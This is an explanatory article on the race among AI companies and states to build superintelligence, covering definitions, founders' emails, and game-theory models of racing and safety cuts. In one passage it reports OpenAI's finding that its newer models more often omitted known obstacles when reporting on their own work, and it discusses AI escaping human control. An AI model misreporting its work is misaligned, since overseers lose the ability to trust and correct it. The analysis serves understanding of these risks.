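# The race to build the first superintelligence: rivalry, secrecy and announcement

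## What the race is for and who is in it

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build the first superintelligence, an artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability. The governments of both countries treat leadership in AI as a strategic goal. Many of those involved expect whoever succeeds first to gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage, and some of them also fear that such a system could escape human control. As of December 2026, superintelligence remains hypothetical.

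### The main terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Nor would a system that matched a competent professional in every field, because it would not greatly exceed human performance.

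That second system would be closer to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. People disagree about where AGI begins, even within companies. When OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A claim to be "first to AGI" therefore means little unless the claimant says which definition it is using.

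Superintelligence has a similar problem, since Bostrom's "greatly" has no unit. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. OpenAI describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants developers to use it alongside other tests. It is a reasonable way to compare one model with the next, but it does not translate directly into how far a system outperforms people at physics or negotiation, which is the subject of Bostrom's definition.

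A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Alignment failures can be minor. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. OpenAI argues that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

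Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI rates its models for this ability. Zvi notes, citing the company's safety documentation, that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a rating of High, the level below Critical. The rating describes what the model can do, and is not evidence that AI systems are already improving themselves without people.

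### From Good's machine to Bostrom's race

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than any of these companies. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

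The argument is weakest at the step from "could design a better machine" to "explosion". Suppose the first round of improvement takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them would take less than 24 months in total. If every round takes twelve months, progress is steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the machine's added ability doesn't make up the difference, progress slows. Good did not show which of these would hold. His proviso about docility is close to the worry that OpenAI's leadership put in writing sixty-one years later.

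Good opened his article with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he used "first" in his title to mean first in history, and had no rival builder in mind.

With Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, being first came to mean being ahead of a rival. Bostrom argued that machines have physical advantages that could carry them well past the human level once they reached it. For example, biological neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Clock speed alone does not make a machine intelligent, and Bostrom's case does not rest on it alone. He then asked what would happen if several projects were trying to build such a machine at once, and whether one of them might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

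Bostrom also defines a race more broadly than everyday usage does. He wrote that a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the other project doesn't exist. A team that wrongly believed it had competitors could hurry just as much as a team that had them, so developers' beliefs about each other matter as much as their actual positions.

### Three things that people call a race

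Writers on AI use "race" to mean market competition, a contest with one winner, or an arms race between states. The three overlap in practice, but each gives developers a different reason to hurry and would probably lead them to behave differently.

They differ mainly in the gap between the prizes for coming first and second. Suppose two developers are equally matched, and skipping a safety test would raise one developer's chance of finishing first from 50 to 60 percent. Skipping the test is worth that gain in probability multiplied by the difference between the two prizes. The numbers below are invented, and only their proportions matter.

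| Kind of race | Worth of coming first | Worth of coming second | Value of a 10-point better chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market competition | 60 | 40 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| Contest with one winner | 100 | 0 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Arms race between states | 100 | −100 | 0.1 × 200 = 20 |

The test is the same in each row and takes the same time. In the market, a developer should run it if it prevents expected harm to the developer worth more than 2. The threshold rises to 10 in the contest and to 20 in the arms race, where the loser may have to live under the winner's power.

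In an ordinary market several companies can do well at once, and a company that slips can recover with its next product. Such a market should bring frequent releases, falling prices and heavy advertising, because customers don't pay for abilities they haven't heard of. November 2026 looked much like this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, listed prices of $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and $40 per million output tokens. That was less than the previous versions cost, and Anthropic promised output up to 30 percent faster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also led with efficiency, offering better results from fewer tokens. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November, eight days after Anthropic's launch.

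In a contest with one winner, developers would spend far more than their sales could justify, since the prize comes at the end. They would have reason to conceal a breakthrough and to keep their best system for their own research, where it could extend their lead. Companies that fell too far behind to catch up would drop out or join a stronger rival, whereas in a market they might do well with a smaller share. Some evidence fits this pattern too. Safe Superintelligence, a company that the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had no product when investors valued it at $30 billion in February 2025. They may have been paying for a chance at the prize, although the valuation would also fit a bet on a famous researcher.

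In an arms race, the participants are governments, and each measures itself against its adversary. They would probably fund systems that no customer would pay for, restrict what their companies share, and deny the other side what it needs. The United States has restricted exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China, partly to preserve its lead, and China has set a target of leading the world in AI by 2030. Neither fact shows that the two governments are racing specifically to build superintelligence, because a state might want better AI for its economy and army without having a view on whether a machine will ever be more intelligent than every human.

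The same act can be part of both a commercial race and a race between countries. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its models' abilities through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The alleged copying would hurt Anthropic's business, but the company also presented it as a threat to national security, warning that foreign developers could remove the safeguards and pass the abilities on to their countries' armed forces.

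OpenAI makes a related distinction when it describes AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses". It argues that companies and countries should keep competing while sharing an interest in common standards for superintelligence, and it rejects "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". This describes the race OpenAI wants. Whether a sole winner emerges depends on the technology, particularly on whether a small lead grows by itself, as it would in the first of Good's cases but not in the others. A company might also have reasons to deny wanting to be the sole winner, whatever it privately expected, because that ambition would alarm regulators and customers.

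### The participants in December 2026

The two leading states are the United States and China. The best-known contenders are five American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's newest models are GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Brockman wrote on 30 November that they want to keep building smarter AI but would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, for which organisations must apply. Google released Hydrogen and the larger Neon in November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,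 wrote an essay in September calling for developers to slow down, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, which makes the Grok models, both endorsed, according to the IBTimes article *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Meta created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 under Alexandr Wang. Wang has since warned that the approach of superintelligence makes the coming year's decisions critical for keeping human control, according to *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), from the Arabic-language news site Elbadil. Safe Superintelligence's only declared purpose is the one in its name. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, whose recent models include V4.1-Flash; Alibaba, which makes the Qwen series and released Qwen4 Max in November; Moonshot AI; and MiniMax.

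No company is clearly in front. Zvi put GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2 on one index that combines many tests and three points behind it on another. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, he judged that Astra had become more intelligent but somewhat less useful, and he kept mostly using an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. He also assumed that American companies' closed models, whose parameters are kept private, had a large lead in capability. If he is right, the contest at the very top is currently among American companies, and China is trying to catch up.

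The participants also have not agreed on what they are trying to win. IBTimes observed in October that none of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had defined "winning" in a filing, and that leads on public tests, in revenue and in distribution are different things. This matters because a developer that does not know which row of the table above it is in does not know how much it would lose by delaying, and may well act on the worst case.

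### Three questions

Several of the developers racing to build superintelligence say it could end human control. If they were competing only for market share, a cautious company could accept coming second. The case for taking larger risks depends on the belief that the winner's lead would become permanent, or that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first.

A company can also change the race without building anything, by hiding what it has or choosing when to reveal it, because a race can depend on what developers believe about their rivals. Current practice is mixed. OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time despite what it called the figure's "competitive sensitivity". In the same statement, it complained of making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers worked to comparable standards.

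Opinion divides most sharply on whether rivalry makes safe development more or less likely. Both sides can draw on OpenAI's statements. The company holds that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. It also reports that in September 2026 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". A developer that expected a single winner, and believed a rival was a few weeks behind, would find it much harder to pause.

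## Why being first looks worth the risk

A developer that accepts extra danger to finish first must believe that winning is worth a great deal or that losing would be terrible. The recurring motives are money, the power a large lead might bring, distrust of whoever else might win, and the belief that someone will build superintelligence whatever any one company does.

OpenAI's early years offer unusually direct evidence of all four. Elon Musk, who co-founded the organisation in 2015, later sued it and Sam Altman. The case made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. A user of LessWrong, a forum about AI risk, gathered them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The record is incomplete, because each side had reasons to publish what helped its case and many passages are blacked out. One commenter suspected that the most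 sensitive conversations had taken place by phone. The lawsuit did not settle what the founders owed each other, because a jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune (2026) reported in May.

### Money

In the emails, money matters mostly as a way of staying in the race. Altman and Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to "avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. According to OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, and by early 2017 its leaders had realised they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power.

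Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not seriously compete with Google. He proposed attaching it to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. OpenAI instead created a company in 2019 that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. A draft of the announcement predicted that success would create far more value than those returns.

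Revenue rewards the owners and pays for the chips that train the next model, so a company that loses customers may also lose its place at the frontier. The prospect of wealth can also distort judgement. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions, and had neglected the question of who would control AGI.

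Profit alone is a poor reason to accept a serious chance of losing control of a superintelligence, because shareholders would suffer along with everyone else. A company that wants only profit would have reason to build one only if it thought the danger was small or expected a competitor to take the same risk anyway.

### A lead that nobody can challenge

The largest prize would be the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He reasoned that AI systems might speed up research so much that years of progress would fit into a few months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites an estimate that AI could plausibly bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that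 pace, a four-month lead would equal forty months of progress at the old speed.

Part of the fear is military. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. Either would leave the enemy's nuclear weapons unable to deter an attack. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon disagrees because he thinks the enemy could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics expect spies to pass the leader's discoveries to its rivals, or point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

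A short lead may not be decisive if production is slow. Suppose the leader's AI designs a missile defence that takes twelve months to build, and a rival reaches the same level of AI four months later. The rival then has eight months to find a way to defeat it before it is finished. A four-month lead would be decisive only if the leader could build hardware very quickly, attack with software alone, or use the time to pull much further ahead.

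### "Better us than them"

Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory of the time, the year before. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a later television interview, quoted by a commenter under the *OpenAI Email Archives*, he said OpenAI exists because he thought Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough.

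Within two years the founders had the same fear about one another. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman. They told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the company structure he wanted would let him become a dictator. They told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive so much. OpenAI was meant to counter a developer its founders did not trust, but within ten years two of them had started competitors. Musk left the board in February 2018 and went on to found xAI, and Sutskever later co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

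The argument from distrust has some logic. Suppose a careful developer has a 10 percent chance of disaster if it wins, its careless rival has a 20 percent chance, and they are equally likely to win. The overall risk is 15 percent. If the careful developer speeds up and raises its chance of winning to 60 percent, the overall risk falls to 14 percent. But if the faster pace leads both to test less, and their chances of disaster rise to 12 and 24 percent, the overall risk becomes 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 24 = 16.8 percent, which is higher than before the careful developer sped up. The developer also has to be right that it is the more careful one, and the emails give little reason to trust anyone's opinion of their own carefulness.

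### "Someone will build it anyway"

Altman began the same email of May 2015 by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and answered "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, building it himself seemed to do the world no extra harm. AI company staff expressed the same thought in a statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted in his newsletter in July 2026. They described every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

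Even if superintelligence is inevitable, a new entrant can make it arrive sooner. Karpathy raised this problem in 2018, arguing that Google could copy any published advance and apply it at a scale OpenAI could not match, so OpenAI's open research "might in fact be making things worse". The belief that superintelligence is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling. If five developers each continue only because they expect the other four to, each is right about the others, even though all five might prefer to stop.

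OpenAI's founders had seen the danger. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In April, Altman sent Musk a draft charter promising that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The weakness is that OpenAI would decide which projects counted as value-aligned, and it was founded out of distrust of the other candidates.

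The founders also discussed how much to share. In January 2016 a critic warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and progress at the end is sudden, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". Everyone should benefit, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, for recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

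Two months later Brockman proposed telling a *Wired* fact checker that OpenAI might not always give its research away immediately, so the founders did not hide that possibility. They were less public about valuing openness because it helped with hiring. Sutskever's safety argument and Karpathy's competitive one are both reasons to share less research, so an outsider who sees a company stop publishing cannot tell which one it acted on.

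### How a lead could grow

A small lead matters more if progress is speeding up. Suppose a developer's first doubling of capability takes four months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and the first *n* take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total. A follower keeps to the same schedule but starts four months later. When the leader completes its first doubling, the follower is just starting, at half the leader's level.

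The leader completes its twentieth doubling after 40 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 35.1 months. The follower, which started four months later, has by then completed about 14.3 doublings in 31.1 months. It is 5.7 doublings behind, so the leader is about 2^5.7 ≈ 52 times as capable. The delay is still only four months, but the leader went through almost six doublings in its last four months, compared with one in its first four.

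The next table compares this case with two others, one in which each doubling takes as long as the last and one in which each takes 10 percent longer than the last. The figures are the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

| Doublings the leader has completed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling the same length | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
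| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 13.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 52 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

All three columns start from the same four-month lead. In the last one the lead nearly disappears, so a developer that expected that outcome would have little reason to take risks for an early start. The first column cannot hold indefinitely, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 40 months. Something such as a shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress before then. Nobody knows what "fifty times as capable" would mean in practice. The follower also stays exactly four months behind only if it learns nothing from the leader, and it will catch up if it can copy the leader's methods.

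### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most likely cause of ever-shorter doubling times is recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models it as a set of feedback loops and finds that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent.

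Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent better AI makes research 0.5 percent more productive, and that 1 percent more productive research makes AI 0.8 percent better. The product of these two effects is 0.4, so an initial improvement of 1 percent leads to a further 0.4 percent, then 0.16 percent, and the total settles at about 1.7 percent. If the product were 1.2, each round would be larger than the one before, and the acceleration would sustain itself. From a rough calculation with existing data, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for this, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also note that AI may get better at the tests used in AI research without getting better at other valuable work. A developer whose growing lead was limited to those tests might not gain much power from it.

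*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two factors that slow the self-improvement loop. Improvements become harder to find as capability rises, and a better model takes time to make researchers more productive. This delay affects a race directly, because a leader gains nothing from the loop until its new model has been in use for a while.

The most detailed published measurement comes from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September 2026 that the company estimated its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. On a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work, which means it performed large parts of a task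 under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

The method leaves room for doubt because an AI system graded work by closely related systems, using evidence that outsiders cannot see. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude examined how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

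The share of work AI does also doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74 percent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

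Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much coding agents speed up its researchers. Contributors at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa estimated that the agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and he notes that some colleagues disagree. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also finds AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. More productive researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and for chips to run them on.

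METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, the assessment rests on a subjective estimate for a single company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. Competition therefore makes it harder for the public to find out how fast AI developers are progressing.

### How long leads have lasted

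Epoch AI's records show that the top position among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, changed often in 2024 and 2025. This is evidence against the leader already pulling away, since one company should then hold the top position for longer and longer. OpenAI's o1-mini set a record on Epoch's index of combined test results on 12 September 2024, and its o1 beat that 96 days later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025 and kept it for 16 days, until OpenAI released o3.

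The margins were small as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and o1 had scored 142.7, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Epoch finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point gap is less than two months of progress. The rise has been linear, which looks more like the middle column of the table than the first, but this is only suggestive because nobody knows how many points on the index correspond to a doubling of capability.

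Public votes also put the leading companies close together. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model with a 25-point lead would win about 54 percent of comparisons. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, so Anthropic's model would win about 61 percent of comparisons between the two.

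Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are close behind closed ones. The best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. These figures are based on users' votes, which may understate the differences between models, because people asking everyday questions might not notice that one model is much better at designing AI experiments.

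These records suggest that being a few months ahead has not so far produced a lasting lead. But they cover only models that companies have made public, and a developer that kept its best system for internal research could be further ahead than they show.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who want to keep racing say that they have no choice. Hunter Ash, a commentator who opposes an agreement to stop, argued in 2026 that if one side builds an aligned superintelligence in secret, the other side loses and has no chance to retaliate. On this view the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by building than by pausing, although both would be better off if both paused. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*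 (Root, 2026), both from the research organisation RAND, also use this model, and the second applies it to the United States and China.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that two equally matched sides can each build or pause. The winner gains as much as the loser loses, but if the winner loses control of its AI, both sides suffer the same disaster. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing −100, disaster −900 and a joint pause 0. If one side builds alone with a 5 percent risk of losing control, its expected payoff is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50. If both build, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, so each side's expected payoff is 0.05 × −900 = −45.

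| What the two sides do | Payoff to A at 5% risk | Payoff to A at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| A builds, B pauses | 50 | −100 |
| A pauses, B builds | −140 | −260 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |

At 5 percent, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A should build whether or not B does, since building gets A 50 instead of 0 if B doesn't build, and −45 instead of −140 if B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and end up at −45, when they could have had 0 if neither had built.

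At 20 percent, A still does better to build if B builds, but prefers to pause if B pauses. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Its two Nash equilibria, where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone, are for both to pause or both to build. The problem is then coordination, because each side wants to pause if it can be sure the other will.

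The change comes at the level of risk where building alone is worth as much as a joint pause. With these numbers, that threshold is 100 ÷ (100 + 900), or 10 percent. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be 1 percent. If the two were equally large, it would be 50 percent, roughly the risk Ash thought an agreement would need. His fear of losing does not affect the threshold, because the threshold depends only on what A gets if B pauses, and A cannot lose to B in that case.

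That fear does affect how much trust a pause requires. At 20 percent risk, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad, at −300, A needs to be 62 percent sure. Close to the threshold, with losing back at −100 and the risk at 11 percent, A needs to be 90 percent sure. A pause is harder still with more competitors. If four rivals are each independently 90 percent likely to pause, the chance that all four do is only 66 percent, so a stag hunt can still end with everyone building.

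Some replies to the essay question the values it assigns to the outcomes. One commenter pointed out that someone who hopes to shape the whole future might value winning as highly as avoiding disaster, but doubted that real decision-makers think this way. The argument is harder to dismiss when the motive is more personal, since a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a long pause as a death sentence. If that hope doubled the value of winning in the example, the threshold would rise from 10 to about 18 percent. The author replied that government officials are not weighing life extension in these decisions, but that company chiefs might be.

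The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a misaligned AI built by the loser could also cause one, a high enough risk would make pausing the better choice whatever the other side did. Katja Grace (2026) argues more broadly in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that although developers behave as if they are racing, going fast is not clearly in their own interest.

The essay also claims that cooperation should be possible by the company leaders' own estimates of the risk, but the evidence for this is thin. Dario Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, which is at or above the threshold if disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero", which is too vague to compare with the threshold.

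Each side also acts on its own estimate of the risk. If A puts it at 3 percent and B at 20, A will build regardless of what B does. B can work this out, and building then becomes its best reply too, so the more optimistic developer decides the outcome for both. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, a personal essay by the blogger act65, similarly concludes that the race stays a prisoner's dilemma only as long as both players believe they can race and win. Evidence that racing makes alignment less likely to succeed would weaken that belief.

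## How a race can trade safety for speed

The build-or-pause games treat the risk of disaster as fixed. But developers also decide how careful to be, and racing can affect that decision. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the decision with a few lines of algebra. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and later researchers have built on it.

### Why teams cut corners

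In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

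The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That point equals two-thirds of the gap between the least and most capable teams possible if μ is 1.5, but only a tenth of the gap if μ is 10.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where *e* is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team builds a safe AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

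Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams then face the same decision, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

To find that s, imagine that one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival raises its payoff from s(1 − e) to s, a difference of se, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × se/μ. The cut also makes the team's AI more likely to cause a disaster by ε. This matters only if the team wins, and it already had a 1/n chance of doing so, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

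se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

For example, if two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.5 both start from complete safety, cutting safety by 0.01 gains a team about 0.0067 and loses it 0.005, so both teams cut. As they become less careful, winning is worth less, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At s = 0.75 the gain has fallen to 0.005, the same as the loss, so neither team wants to cut further. The risk of disaster is then 25 percent.

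| Teams | Enmity | μ/(en), with μ = 1.5 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.50, so s = 1 | none |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |

Going from two teams to five does not change how much a cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning. But each team now has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster. A cut of 0.01 raises that risk by 0.002 instead of 0.005, so the teams keep cutting until s reaches 0.3.

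Halving enmity halves the value of beating a rival. If two teams were completely safe, each would then gain about 0.0033 and lose 0.005 by cutting its safety by 0.01, so neither does. Three teams would also stay completely safe at this level of enmity, but adding a fourth would raise the risk to 25 percent.

Cutting corners doesn't help the teams as a group, because they all cut equally and their chances of winning don't change. With five teams and e = 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, compared with 0.2 if all were completely safe. But a team that chose complete safety while the others stayed at a safety level of 0.3 would win less than 1 percent of the time.

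Nobody knows how to measure μ for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are in more danger if they know their own capability, or everyone's, than if they know neither.

### Dividing the same resources among more companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. More competitors might bring more money and staff, some of which could go to safety, so the paper isolates the effect of competition by holding total resources fixed. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more companies, more of those resources go to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once it arrives.

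They also find that above a critical number of companies, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer competitors, a company can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

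Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to a company, every company loses 200 in a disaster, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. The company that builds AGI then expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and every company would prefer that nobody built it. But a company that drops out while the others continue still expects to lose 0.4 × 200 = 80. If it stays in with a 10 percent chance of winning, it expects a slightly better result of 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 − 80 = −74.

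This reasoning holds only if the company's departure would barely change the risk. If its departure cut the risk from 40 to 36 percent, its expected payoff from dropping out would be −72, and it should leave. A company with a small chance of winning may therefore gain more by making the race less crowded than by staying in it, although it would have to believe that nobody would take its place.

In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. When there are few, they also use the extra resources to make AGI safer, but above the critical number, extra resources make it more dangerous. Restricting access to chips could therefore increase the risk per system in an industry with two or three developers, even though it would reduce that risk in a crowded one.

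Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think consolidation or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances. A company could also benefit from committing to spend more on safety if its rivals believed the commitment, because they would respond by slowing down. This differs from the usual complaint that a careful company falls behind.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that when developers expect to lose from AGI, a larger possible disaster does nothing to deter them from deploying before a rival.

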